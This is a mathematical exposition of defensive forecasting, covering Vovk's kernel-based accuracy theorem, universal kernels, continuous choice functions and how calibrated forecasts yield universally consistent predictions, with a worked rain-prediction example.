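Let $f(x, P, y)$ be a function of the datum, the forecast and the outcome. Write $\bar f(x, P)$ for its expected value when $y$ is drawn from $P$. In round $n$, the value at the actual outcome differs from the expected value under the forecast by

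$$d_n = f(x_n, P_n, y_n) - \bar f(x_n, P_n),$$

and the average difference over $N$ rounds is $A_N(f) = (d_1 + \cdots + d_N)/N$.

If $A_N(f)$ is close to zero, the average of $f$ is about what we would expect if the outcomes had been drawn from the forecasts. The three properties differ only in which functions we use:

- For calibration, $f$ depends on the forecast and the outcome.
- For resolution, $f$ depends on the datum and the outcome.
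- For the joint condition, $f$ may depend on all three.

If the outcomes are 0 and 1 and $p$ is the forecast probability of 1, then

$$f(x,p,y) - \bigl(p f(x,p,1) + (1-p) f(x,p,0)\bigr) = (y-p)\bigl(f(x,p,1) - f(x,p,0)\bigr).$$

$A_N(f)$ is the average error, with each error weighted by a function of the datum and the forecast. If the outcomes are $1, 0, 1, 0, \ldots$ and every forecast is $1/2$, any weight that depends only on the forecast is constant, and the average tends to zero. A weight of 1 on odd rounds and 0 on even rounds makes the average tend to $1/4$.

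In the table, a weight that depends only on the wind or only on the forecast gives a sum of zero over each cycle, and so does the sum of two such weights. The problem appears when we multiply two such weights. If we write the wind as $x = 0$ for east and $x = 1$ for west, the weight $xp$ gives $-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac29$ per cycle, or about 0.037 per round.

With more than two outcomes, $f$ can test more than simple frequencies. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers forecasts of the amount of rain in all 50 US states, where each outcome is a list of 50 numbers. If $f$ is the product of the amounts in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, $A_N(f)$ tests whether the forecasts reflect that storms often hit both states. The paper treats each $f$ as a way to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. If no $f$ in a given class tells them apart in the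 long run, the forecasts have online outcome indistinguishability.

### Why the groups need soft edges

The definitions above don't specify what "close" means. One option is a sharp boundary, for instance counting only forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, so that the weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Dawid's example rules out deterministic forecasts that are calibrated on all such groups.

Vovk therefore uses continuous weights, which he calls "fuzzy points". For the interval from $a$ to $b$, the weight $w(p)$ could rise steadily from 0 at $a - \delta$ to 1 at $a + \delta$, and fall from 1 to 0 between $b - \delta$ and $b + \delta$. Very close forecasts then have almost the same weight, even on opposite sides of a boundary, so errors just below the boundary can offset opposite errors just above it.

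Soft edges have a cost, which Vovk calculates. With suitable features, the K29* algorithm guarantees

$$\left|\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - p_n)\,w(p_n)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{N}{3}\left(\frac{1}{\delta} + (b-a)^2\right)}.$$

For the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 with $\delta = 0.01$, the bound after a million rounds is about 5,800. If 100,000 forecasts fall well inside the interval and none on its edges, their average error is at most 0.058. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the bound is ten times as large and allows an average error of 0.58, which makes it practically useless. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity. The interval must also contain many more than $\sqrt{N}$ forecasts for the bound on their average error to be small.

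### Accuracy for every continuous function

Suppose that $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ are compact metric spaces, and let $\mathcal{P}(\mathbf{Y})$ be the set of all probability distributions on $\mathbf{Y}$, with weak convergence. Vovk proves that there is a forecasting strategy for which

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} A_N(f) = 0 \quad\text{for every continuous } f: \mathbf{X}\times\mathcal{P}(\mathbf{Y})\times\mathbf{Y}\to\mathbb{R},$$

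however Reality plays. As in the definition of universal consistency, the strategy comes before the function, and the same strategy works for all functions. The theorem extends to locally compact spaces, provided that the data and outcomes stay in a compact set, by the method of switching to ever larger sets.

The true probabilities also satisfy this condition. Vovk shows that if the outcomes are random and each $P_n$ is the true distribution of $y_n$ given everything known before it, then with probability one $A_N(f)$ tends to zero for all continuous $f$ at once.

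The forecasting algorithm from the previous section ensures that the errors average out for any finite list of features, and therefore for every linear combination of them. But on an infinite space, no finite list has combinations that come close to every continuous function. The proof therefore uses infinitely many features, which is feasible because the algorithm needs only their inner products.

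### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel on a set $\Omega$ is a function $k(\omega, \omega')$ of two points that is symmetric and positive definite. The latter means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} t_i t_j\, k(\omega_i, \omega_j) \ge 0$$

for all points $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_m$ and all real numbers $t_1, \ldots, t_m$. One can usually think of $k(\omega, \omega')$ as the similarity of the two points. The inner product of two feature vectors, $\langle\Phi(\omega), \Phi(\omega')\rangle$, is always a kernel, because the double sum is then the squared norm of $\sum_i t_i\Phi(\omega_i)$.

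Conversely, every kernel is the inner product of some features. For each point $\omega$, take the function $k_\omega$ whose value at $\omega'$ is $k(\omega, \omega')$, and use this function as the feature vector of $\omega$. Define the inner product of two such functions as

$$\langle k_\omega, k_{\omega'}\rangle = k(\omega, \omega'),$$

and extend it to all finite combinations $\sum_i t_i k_{\omega_i}$. The double sum above is the squared norm of such a combination. After adding the limits of these combinations, we have a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with an inner product in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges. This is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of $k$, and each kernel has exactly one.

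The name comes from the reproducing property: for every function $f$ in the space and every point $\omega$,

$$f(\omega) = \langle f, k_\omega\rangle.$$

For a combination $f = \sum_i t_i k_{\omega_i}$, this follows from the definition of the inner product, since both sides equal $\sum_i t_i k(\omega_i, \omega)$. The function $k_\omega$ is called the representer of $\omega$.

One example is the Fermi–Sobolev space of functions on $[0,1]$, where $\|f\|^2$ is the square of the integral of $f$ plus the integral of its squared slope. A function has a large norm in this space if its average is far from zero or if it is steep. Vovk derives the representer of a point $s$:

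$$k_s(t) = \tfrac12\min(s,t)^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-s,1-t)^2 + \tfrac56.$$

We can check the reproducing property for $f(t) = t$. The integral of $f$ is $1/2$ and its slope is 1. The integral of $k_s$ is 1, and its slope is $t$ to the left of $s$ and $t - 1$ to the right. The inner product is the product of the two integrals plus the integral of the product of the slopes, which gives

$$\frac12 + \frac{s^2}{2} - \frac{(1-s)^2}{2} = s = f(s).$$

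### The square-root bound

To use this for forecasting, let $\Omega = \mathbf{X}\times\mathcal{P}(\mathbf{Y})\times\mathbf{Y}$ and choose a continuous kernel on $\Omega$. The features of a round are the representer of what happened, and the algorithm works with the difference between this representer and its expected value under the forecast:

$$\Psi_n = k_{x_n, P_n, y_n} - \int_{\mathbf{Y}} k_{x_n, P_n, y}\,P_n(dy).$$

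By the reproducing property, the term for round $n$ in $N A_N(f)$ is $\langle f, \Psi_n\rangle$. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

$$|N A_N(f)| = \left|\left\langle f, \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Psi_n\right\rangle\right| \le \|f\|\left\|\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Psi_n\right\| \le \|f\|\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|\Psi_n\|^2}.$$

The last step is the norm inequality that the algorithm guarantees.

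Let $c$ be the least upper bound of the norms of the representers, which is also the least upper bound of $\sqrt{k(\omega,\omega)}$. No function with norm 1 takes a value above $c$, because $f(\omega) = \langle f, k_\omega\rangle \le \|f\|\,\|k_\omega\|$. Since $\Psi_n$ is the difference of two vectors with norm at most $c$, its norm is at most $2c$. This gives Vovk's bound,

$$|N A_N(f)| \le 2c\,\|f\|\sqrt{N},$$

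for all $N$ and all $f$ in the space.

For binary outcomes, K29* improves the factor $2c$ to $c/2$, where $c$ is now the constant for a kernel on pairs of datum and forecast. In the Fermi–Sobolev space, $c^2 = 4/3$ and the soft-edged weight $w$ has squared norm $1/\delta + (b-a)^2$. Together, these values give the earlier bound for intervals.

The kernel also makes the algorithm easier to interpret. In K29, it replaces the inner product in Skeptic's bet, so the bet weights each past error by the similarity between the round where it occurred and the current round with forecast $p$.

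The bet $\sum_{s<n} (y_s - p_s)k_{x_s,p_s}$ is a function of the datum and the forecast. Used to weight the past errors, it gives the largest total of any function with the same norm. Skeptic therefore always bets on the test on which the forecasts have done worst so far. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, show that defensive forecasting amounts to finding this test with a standard learning algorithm, follow-the-regularized-leader, and then choosing a forecast that neutralises it. They also point out that defensive forecasting already guaranteed multicalibration for functions in an RKHS years before others introduced that notion in 2018.

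### From one space to all continuous functions

The bound covers only functions in the RKHS. A kernel on a compact space is universal if functions in its RKHS can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy at all points at once. The kernel with features $1$, $x$ and $p$ is not universal because it gives only linear weights, and the forecasts in the table pass every test with such a weight.

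The standard example of a universal kernel is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(\omega, \omega') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\omega - \omega'\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

on a compact set in Euclidean space, with any width $\sigma > 0$. We can use it whenever the data are bounded vectors and there are finitely many outcomes, because each forecast is then a finite list of probabilities. Since $k(\omega,\omega) = 1$, the constant $c$ is 1.

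Vovk finds it somewhat counterintuitive that the width does not matter, as one might expect the space to contain only functions that are nearly straight at scales below $\sigma$. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension, where

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = e^{-s^2/\sigma^2}\,e^{-t^2/\sigma^2}\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{j!}\left(\frac{2st}{\sigma^2}\right)^j.$$

The features are therefore all the powers $1, t, t^2, \ldots$, each multiplied by $e^{-t^2/\sigma^2}$ and a constant. If $f$ is a continuous function on an interval, Weierstrass's approximation theorem gives a polynomial $q$ close to $f(t)\,e^{t^2/\sigma^2}$. Then $q(t)\,e^{-t^2/\sigma^2}$ belongs to the space and is at least as close to $f$. But the constants for high powers are tiny, so a function that needs these powers has a very large norm. A wide kernel can approximate rapidly varying functions, but its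 bound for them is poor.

If the outcomes can be any numbers in an interval, a finite list of numbers no longer describes a forecast, and $\Omega$ does not fit into a Euclidean space. Vovk therefore maps $\Omega$ into the Hilbert cube, the space of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, and constructs a universal kernel there. This works for every compact metric space. Putting another distance into the Gaussian formula may not give a kernel. On a sphere, for example, the distance along the surface does not give a positive definite function for every width.

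*Explicit Universal and Approximate-Universal Kernels on Compact Metric Spaces* (Tanguy, 2025) gives a more explicit construction. Tanguy chooses a sequence of reference points that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space, and describes each point by the list of its distances to the reference points, multiplied by factors that shrink along the sequence. The Gaussian kernel is then applied to these lists. A computer can't store infinite lists, but Tanguy shows that kernels built from finite lists can still approximate every continuous function up to a known error.

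Now run the forecasting algorithm with a universal kernel. Let $f$ be any continuous function, let $\epsilon > 0$, and choose a function $g$ in the RKHS that differs from $f$ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. Replacing $f$ with $g$ changes the value at the actual outcome by at most $\epsilon$, and the expected value by at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

$$|A_N(f)| \le |A_N(g)| + 2\epsilon \le \frac{2c\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{N}} + 2\epsilon.$$

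As $N$ grows, the first term on the right goes to zero, so the upper limit of $|A_N(f)|$ is at most $2\epsilon$. This is true for every $\epsilon$, so $A_N(f)$ tends to zero. Forecaster does not need to know $f$, $g$ or $\epsilon$, which appear only in the proof.

### No common rate and no sharp groups

The theorem gives no rate at which $A_N(f)$ goes to zero, because the norm of $g$ can be arbitrarily large. No forecaster could guarantee a common rate for all continuous functions, even those with values between $-1$ and $1$, because one can again draw a function after the outcomes are known. If the data are distinct numbers in $[0,1]$, some continuous function with values between $-1$ and $1$ equals $1$ at the data where the error was positive and $-1$ where it was negative. When the errors are weighted by this function, their average is the average size of the errors, which Reality can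 keep at $1/2$ or more.

The same rate can hold for every function in a smaller family. Perdomo and Recht discuss smooth calibration, a notion due to Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, which uses all weights $w(p)$ with values between 0 and 1 and slope between $-1$ and 1. The Fermi–Sobolev norm of these weights is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so K29* keeps the weighted sum of errors below $0.82\sqrt{N}$ for all of them at once.

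The theorem also does not guarantee calibration on sharply defined groups of forecasts. A continuous weight can approximate a sharp one as closely as we like, but the forecasts may cluster where the two differ.

Perdomo and Recht recover sharp groups by rounding each forecast at random to one of the two nearest points of a grid. On a grid with spacing 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, which keeps its expected value at 0.89. The probability of landing on a given grid point is then a continuous, tent-shaped function of the original forecast, so the square-root bound applies to it. A finer grid reduces the rounding errors but makes the tents steeper. With about $N^{1/3}$ grid points, the sum of errors at each point is of order $N^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$.

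The difference is much larger when outcomes are vectors with $d$ coordinates. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo bring the average error below $\epsilon$ for functions in an RKHS in on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. They contrast this with calibration on sharp groups, where the number of rounds needed is at least $d$ raised to a power that grows with $1/\epsilon$.

Sharp groups of data are easier to handle than sharp groups of forecasts, because the square-root bound requires the kernel to be continuous in the forecast and the outcome but not in the datum. Forecaster can therefore add a feature such as "cloud cover of at least 0.5" and get the same kind of bound for it. This does not work for all thresholds at once, because Reality could again place the data around a threshold that depends on the forecasts.

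## How are accurate forecasts turned into universally consistent predictions?

Forecasts that pass every continuous test can stand in for true probabilities when Predictor has to choose a prediction. In each round, Forecaster makes a forecast $P_n$, and Predictor announces the prediction with the smallest expected loss under $P_n$. Forecaster is now just a part of Predictor's algorithm, and nobody else needs to see the forecasts. Write

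$$\lambda(x, \gamma, P) = \int_{\mathbf{Y}} \lambda(x, \gamma, y)\,P(dy)$$

for the expected loss of the prediction $\gamma$ under the forecast $P$. A choice function is a function $G(x, P)$ whose value is always a prediction with the smallest expected loss. If the outcomes are 0 and 1 and $p$ is the forecast probability of 1, the best prediction under square loss is $p$ itself, and the same is true for logarithmic loss.

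In his paper on convex losses, Vovk presents this as an instance of a general recipe. The recipe is to choose a goal that you could reach if you knew the true probabilities, find the law of probability used to prove that you would reach it, and replace the true probabilities with forecasts that satisfy this law on every sequence. The goal must involve only observable quantities and be achievable whatever the true probabilities are. Doing as well as every continuous rule is such a goal, but low loss is not, because nobody can predict a fair coin.

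### Where the best prediction jumps

Under absolute loss, with outcomes 0 and 1 and predictions between them, the expected loss is

$$\lambda(\gamma, p) = p(1-\gamma) + (1-p)\gamma = p + (1-2p)\gamma.$$

The best prediction is 0 if $p < 1/2$ and 1 if $p > 1/2$. At $p = 1/2$ every prediction has the same expected loss, and Vovk compares the predictor to Buridan's ass, which cannot decide between two equally attractive options. The choice function jumps from 0 to 1 as the forecast $p$ passes $1/2$, whatever the predictor chooses at $1/2$ itself.

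We would like to apply the accuracy theorem to Predictor's own loss, $\lambda(x, G(x,P), y)$, but the theorem covers only continuous functions, and this loss jumps wherever $G$ does.

In Dawid's example, Reality announces 1 exactly when $p_n < 1/2$. If the forecasts pass every continuous test, their average distance from $1/2$ must go to zero. This follows from the test with weight $1/2 - p$, because each error multiplied by this weight is at least half the distance from $p_n$ to $1/2$. Suppose Predictor announces 0 for forecasts below $1/2$ and 1 for all others. Every prediction is wrong, so Predictor loses 1 per round, although its expected loss under the forecasts is only about $1/2$. The constant prediction $1/2$ also loses $1/2$ per round.

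*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, 2025) describes the same mismatch. Forecasts can score well on calibration measures that change continuously with the forecasts, while people who act on those forecasts do badly because their best decisions change abruptly. One remedy in that paper is to add noise to the forecasts, whereas Vovk makes the decisions continuous.

### Blending nearby optima

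For absolute loss, we can replace the jump with a ramp. Let $G(p)$ be 0 up to $1/2 - \delta$, 1 from $1/2 + \delta$ on, and

$$G(p) = \frac12 + \frac{p - 1/2}{2\delta}$$

in between. To see what this costs, take a forecast $p = 1/2 - u$ with $0 \le u \le \delta$. The best prediction is 0, with expected loss $p$. The ramp gives $\gamma = 1/2 - u/(2\delta)$ and an expected loss of $p + 2u\gamma$, so the shortfall is

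$$2u\left(\frac12 - \frac{u}{2\delta}\right) = u - \frac{u^2}{\delta}.$$

The excess expected loss is largest at $u = \delta/2$, where it equals $\delta/4$, and by symmetry the same holds above $1/2$. For example, with $\delta = 0.04$, a forecast of 0.48 leads to the prediction 0.25, whose expected loss is 0.49 instead of the minimum 0.48. Because the predictions now change continuously with the forecasts, Predictor's average loss against Dawid's Reality approaches its average expected loss, about $1/2$.

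The ramp works because a prediction between two nearly optimal ones is itself nearly optimal. Vovk proves that predictions can be chosen continuously and nearly optimally for every convex loss. Suppose that the data, outcomes and predictions come from compact spaces and that the prediction space is convex. Let $z = (x, P)$ be a datum and a forecast, and let $\lambda(z, \gamma)$ be the expected loss of the prediction $\gamma$ when the outcome is drawn from $P$. For a given $\epsilon > 0$, we want a continuous function $G$ such that $\lambda(z, G(z))$ is within $\epsilon$ of the smallest possible expected loss for every $z$.

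Since everything is compact and the loss is continuous, there is a distance $r$ such that moving $z$ by less than $r$ changes the expected loss of every prediction by less than $\epsilon/2$. Choose finitely many points $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ such that every $z$ is within $r$ of at least one of them, and let $\gamma_i$ be a best prediction at $z_i$. Now give each of these points the weight

$$\phi_i(z) = \frac{\max(0,\; r - d(z, z_i))}{\sum_j \max(0,\; r - d(z, z_j))},$$

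where $d$ is the distance. The weights are continuous, they sum to 1, and $\phi_i$ is zero at a distance of $r$ or more from $z_i$. Mathematicians call such a family a partition of unity. The choice function is the weighted average $G(z) = \sum_i \phi_i(z)\gamma_i$. For any other prediction $\gamma$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda(z, G(z)) &\le \sum_i \phi_i(z)\,\lambda(z, \gamma_i) \\
&\le \sum_i \phi_i(z)\,\lambda(z_i, \gamma_i) + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \\
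&\le \sum_i \phi_i(z)\,\lambda(z_i, \gamma) + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \\
&\le \lambda(z, \gamma) + \epsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality follows from convexity. The second and fourth hold because only points within $r$ of $z$ have positive weight, and the third because $\gamma_i$ is optimal at $z_i$.

When the spaces are compact, the proof needs convexity only to ensure that a continuous choice function exists, so it also works for any non-convex loss that has one. Perdomo and Recht therefore assume only that the loss is bounded and that, for each outcome, the loss of the best prediction depends continuously on the forecast. For example, the loss $(y - \gamma^2)^2$ on $[0,1]$ is not convex in $\gamma$, but the best prediction for a forecast $p$ is $\sqrt{p}$, which is continuous in $p$.

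For the square root loss $\sqrt{|y - \gamma|}$, however, every continuous choice function predicts poorly for some forecast. The best prediction is again 0 or 1, with expected loss $\min(p, 1-p)$. A continuous function that comes close to 0 for small $p$ and close to 1 for large $p$ must equal $1/2$ for some forecast. Its expected loss there is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707$, at least 0.207 more than the minimum. A function that never reaches $1/2$ does even worse at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. Reality could force the same excess of 0.207 per round on any deterministic predictor.

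### The chain of comparisons

Now let the forecasts satisfy the accuracy theorem, let $G$ be a continuous choice function with shortfall at most $\epsilon$, and let Predictor announce $\gamma_n = G(x_n, P_n)$. As before, $L_N$ and $L_N(D)$ are the total losses of Predictor and of a rule $D$. Write $\bar L_N$ and $\bar L_N(D)$ for the totals of their expected losses under the forecasts. For every continuous rule $D$,

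$$\begin{aligned}
L_N &= \bar L_N + o(N) \\
&\le \bar L_N(D) + \epsilon N + o(N) \\
&= L_N(D) + \epsilon N + o(N),
\end{aligned}$$

where $o(N)$ stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with $N$.

The first line replaces Predictor's actual loss with its expected loss under the forecasts. The two differ by the sum of the errors for the function $f(x, P, y) = \lambda(x, G(x,P), y)$, which depends on the datum, the forecast and the outcome. This step therefore uses the joint condition, calibration-cum-resolution, but only for one function that Predictor knows in advance. If the loss does not depend on the datum, $G$ need not depend on it either, and calibration is enough.

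The second line compares Predictor with the rule, and it holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate. In every round, Predictor's expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the smallest possible expected loss, so it exceeds the rule's by at most $\epsilon$.

The last line replaces the rule's expected loss with its actual loss. Here the function is $f(x, y) = \lambda(x, D(x), y)$, which does not depend on the forecast, so this step uses resolution. Predictor does not know which rule it will be compared with, so resolution must hold for all continuous rules at once. The proof uses the rule's continuity only in this step.

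When the loss does not depend on the datum, Predictor therefore needs calibration and resolution but not the joint condition. The forecasts in the earlier table with the wind directions have the first two properties but fail the joint condition. If Predictor uses them as predictions under square loss, its average loss over the six-round cycle is $2/9 \approx 0.222$, which equals its expected loss $p(1-p)$. It rains on half the days with each wind, so every rule based only on the wind has an average loss of at least $1/4$. Predictor does better than all these rules even though its forecasts fail the joint condition, because a rule could exploit that failure only by using the forecast as well as the wind.

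Work on omniprediction uses the same argument. An omnipredictor is a set of forecasts that works for many loss functions at once. Each user who minimises their own expected loss under the forecasts does nearly as well as the best rule in a given class. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that forecasts have this property if expected losses hardly change when outcomes drawn from the forecasts replace real ones. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) calls the accuracy needed in the first line "Decision OI" and that needed in the last line "Hypothesis OI", where OI stands for outcome indistinguishability. If both hold to within $\epsilon$, the forecasts are an omnipredictor to within $2\epsilon$. Forecasts that satisfy Vovk's accuracy theorem also work for many users, because they do not depend on the loss function. Each user with a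 continuous convex loss needs only a suitable choice function.

### A forecaster with two jobs

The chain leaves Predictor with an average regret of up to $\epsilon$ because it uses the same choice function in every round. Predictor can instead use a better one each round, with a shortfall below $2^{-n}$ in round $n$. The shortfalls then sum to less than $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. For absolute loss, a ramp with $\delta = 2^{-n}$ is good enough, and by round 20 it is about two millionths wide.

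But the accuracy theorem concerns one fixed function, and the first line of the chain now involves a new and steeper function in every round. Vovk solves this by making Predictor's own loss one of the features that Forecaster has to get right. Let $G_n$ be the choice function for round $n$, and let $\ell_n(y)$ be the loss of the prediction $G_n(x_n, P_n)$ if the outcome is $y$. Then

$$a_n = \ell_n(y_n) - \int_{\mathbf{Y}} \ell_n(y)\,P_n(dy)$$

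is the amount by which Predictor's loss exceeds its expected loss. This is a single number. It is never larger than the difference between the largest and the smallest possible loss, however steep $G_n$ is, so the steepness does not weaken the bound.

For the last line of the chain, Forecaster needs resolution for all rules. Take a universal kernel on pairs of datum and outcome, with representers $k_{x,y}$, and let

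$$b_n = k_{x_n, y_n} - \int_{\mathbf{Y}} k_{x_n, y}\,P_n(dy).$$

The two sets of features can now be joined into one vector $(a_n, b_n)$, whose squared norm is $a_n^2 + \|b_n\|^2$. Both parts have expected value zero under the forecast, and both depend continuously on the forecast, because $G_n$ is continuous. The forecasting algorithm therefore applies to the joint vector and guarantees

$$\left(\sum_{n=1}^N a_n\right)^2 + \left\|\sum_{n=1}^N b_n\right\|^2 \le \sum_{n=1}^N \left(a_n^2 + \|b_n\|^2\right) \le C^2 N$$

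for some constant $C$ that depends on the loss and the kernel. Neither term on the left can be larger than the total, so $|\sum a_n|$ and $\|\sum b_n\|$ are both at most $C\sqrt{N}$.

This is enough to prove the deterministic theorem for compact spaces. Given a continuous rule $D$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, choose a function $f$ in the RKHS that differs from $\lambda(x, D(x), y)$ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. The same three steps as before give the regret bound

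$$R_N(D) \le C\bigl(\|f\| + 1\bigr)\sqrt{N} + 1 + 2\epsilon N.$$

Dividing by $N$ shows that the upper limit of the average regret is at most $2\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ appears only in the proof here, whereas it was built into the algorithm in the earlier chain, the bound holds for every $\epsilon > 0$, and the upper limit is therefore at most zero.

With two outcomes, Predictor can avoid approximate choice functions. In the paper on convex losses, Vovk lets Forecaster announce a pair $(p, q)$ of numbers between 0 and 1, where $p$ is the forecast and $q$ only breaks ties. The pairs are in dictionary order, first by $p$ and then by $q$. Under absolute loss, Predictor announces 0 if $p < 1/2$, 1 if $p > 1/2$, and $q$ if $p = 1/2$. The prediction therefore rises continuously from 0 to 1 as $q$ increases at $p = 1/2$. The intermediate value theorem still holds for functions that are continuous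 in this order, so Forecaster can find a suitable pair, and each prediction is exactly optimal.

### The algorithm at work

For square loss and outcomes 0 and 1, the algorithm is simple enough to run by hand. The choice function is $G(p) = p$, and $a_n$ equals $(1 - 2p_n)(y_n - p_n)$. A kernel $k(x, x')$ on the data is enough for resolution, because only the difference between a rule's losses for the two outcomes, $1 - 2D(x)$, matters. If we use the K29 algorithm, Skeptic's bet is

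$$S_n(p) = A_n(1 - 2p) + B_n,$$

with

$$A_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (1 - 2p_i)(y_i - p_i), \qquad B_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} k(x_i, x_n)(y_i - p_i).$$

$A_n$ is the amount by which Predictor's total loss so far exceeds its expected loss, and $B_n$ is the sum of past errors, weighted by how similar their data were to the present datum. If $A_n$ is positive, the algorithm predicts

$$p_n = \frac12 + \frac{B_n}{2A_n},$$

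or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the interval.

We return to the cloud-cover example with a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma = 0.3$, so the similarity of 0.8 and 0.2 is $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. Any prediction will do in round 1, and we choose $1/2$.

| Round | Cloud cover | $A_n$ | $B_n$ | Prediction | Outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.009 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
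| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.482 | 0.741 | 1 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.875 | −0.986 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.741 | 0.923 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.810 | −0.985 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.810 | 0.818 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 2, the algorithm corrects too strongly for a barely relevant error and predicts rain with certainty. This mistake makes $A_n$ positive and the later corrections more moderate. From round 6 on, every prediction is exactly right. The total loss stays at about 1.32, so the average loss goes to zero. If the cloud cover were 0.81 one morning, the kernel would treat it almost like 0.8, which the split average could not do.

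Perdomo and Recht remark that online gradient descent, a standard learning algorithm, is similar to defensive forecasting, although they do not know how to derive one from the other. For linear rules, gradient descent predicts with a sum of past errors weighted by the similarity of the data, multiplied by a step size, as in the formula for $p_n$. The user chooses the step size in gradient descent, whereas here it is $1/(2A_n)$, which depends on the earlier rounds of the game.

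Forecasts made in this way may be useful only for the decision at hand. For absolute loss with ramps, the term $1 - 2p$ in Skeptic's bet becomes $1 - 2G_n(p)$, which is 1 below the ramp and $-1$ above it. The bet can then have an isolated root only on the ramp. The algorithm therefore always forecasts 0, 1 or a number very close to $1/2$, even if it rains on 70% of days regardless of the data. These forecasts lead to good predictions under absolute loss, but they can be poor estimates of the chance of rain. Adding more features to the joint vector can make the forecasts calibrated as well, and Perdomo and Recht regard this as an advantage of the method over other on-line algorithms.

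### When the data escape

So far, all the spaces have been compact. In the general case, Predictor has an algorithm for each pair of compact sets $A$ of data and $B$ of outcomes, and must decide which to use and when to switch. Vovk leaves these decisions to Remover, the player in the game of removal described earlier who tries to drive Evader out of every compact set.

In Euclidean space, Remover can name the balls of radius $1, 2, 3, \ldots$ around the origin. Evader's $n$th point is more than $n$ away from the origin, so the points are unbounded. The same idea works in any locally compact space that is a union of countably many compact sets. Remover names compact sets $K_1, K_2, \ldots$ that cover the space, each in the interior of the next. If Evader's points had a compact closure, finitely many of the interiors would cover that closure, so a single $K_n$ would contain all the points,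 including the $n$th, which Evader had to choose outside $K_n$.

Other locally compact metric spaces split into disjoint open pieces of this kind, possibly uncountably many, and Remover plays the same strategy in each piece that Evader visits. If Evader visits infinitely many pieces, Evader's points cannot be precompact, because no finite number of pieces covers them. Otherwise, infinitely many of the points are in one piece, and Remover's strategy in that piece wins.

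While predicting, Predictor also plays this game as Evader, with pairs of datum and outcome as points. Remover names a set $A_1 \times B_1$, and Predictor uses the algorithm for $A_1$ and $B_1$ until some pair $(x_n, y_n)$ falls outside it. Predictor then gives this pair to Remover as Evader's move, receives a larger set $A_2 \times B_2$, and restarts with the algorithm for that set. (If the datum alone is outside $A_1$, Predictor can announce anything in that round.) Since Remover's strategy wins, there are only finitely many restarts if the pairs stay in a compact set. The last algorithm then runs forever, and the earlier losses do not matter in the long run.

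### Rules that make remote predictions

It remains to show that, for a compact-type loss, a rival rule gains nothing by predicting outside some compact set. For fixed $A$ and $B$, let $\gamma_0$ be a default prediction and $M_1$ its largest loss for data in $A$ and outcomes in $B$. There is a compact set $C_1$ of predictions outside which the loss exceeds $M_1 + 1$ for all such data and outcomes. Whenever a rule predicts outside $C_1$, predicting $\gamma_0$ instead would give a smaller loss.

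Simply replacing all these predictions with $\gamma_0$ would make the rule jump at the edge of $C_1$. Vovk therefore surrounds $C_1$ with a larger compact convex set $C_2$ and defines a new rule

$$D'(x) = w\,D(x) + (1 - w)\,\gamma_0,$$

where the weight $w$ depends on $D(x)$ and falls continuously from 1 on $C_1$ to 0 outside $C_2$. By convexity, the loss of $D'(x)$ is at most the weighted average of the losses of $D(x)$ and $\gamma_0$. Wherever $w$ is less than 1, $\gamma_0$ has the smaller loss of the two. So $D'$ is continuous, stays in $C_2$, and never loses more than $D$ as long as the data and outcomes are in $A$ and $B$.

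One can define a convex set $C_2$ directly from the loss. Let $M_2$ be the largest loss of any prediction in $C_1$, fix one datum $x_0$ in $A$ and one outcome $y_0$ in $B$, and let $C_2$ contain all predictions $\gamma$ with $\lambda(x_0, \gamma, y_0) \le M_2 + 1$. This set is convex because the loss is convex, and compact because the loss is continuous and compact-type. It contains $C_1$ in its interior because losses on $C_1$ are at most $M_2$. Vovk instead obtains $C_2$ from a theorem about convex hulls in Fréchet spaces, but the hull could extend beyond the prediction space if that space is not closed.

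For example, take square loss with outcomes between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\gamma_0 = 0$. Then $M_1 = 1$, and $C_1$ is the interval from about $-2.41$ to $2.41$. The largest loss on $C_1$ is $M_2 \approx 11.66$, and with $y_0 = 0$ the set $C_2$ extends from about $-3.56$ to $3.56$. If the weight falls linearly, the modified rule predicts about 1.46 where the original predicts 3, and 1.46 is closer to every possible outcome.

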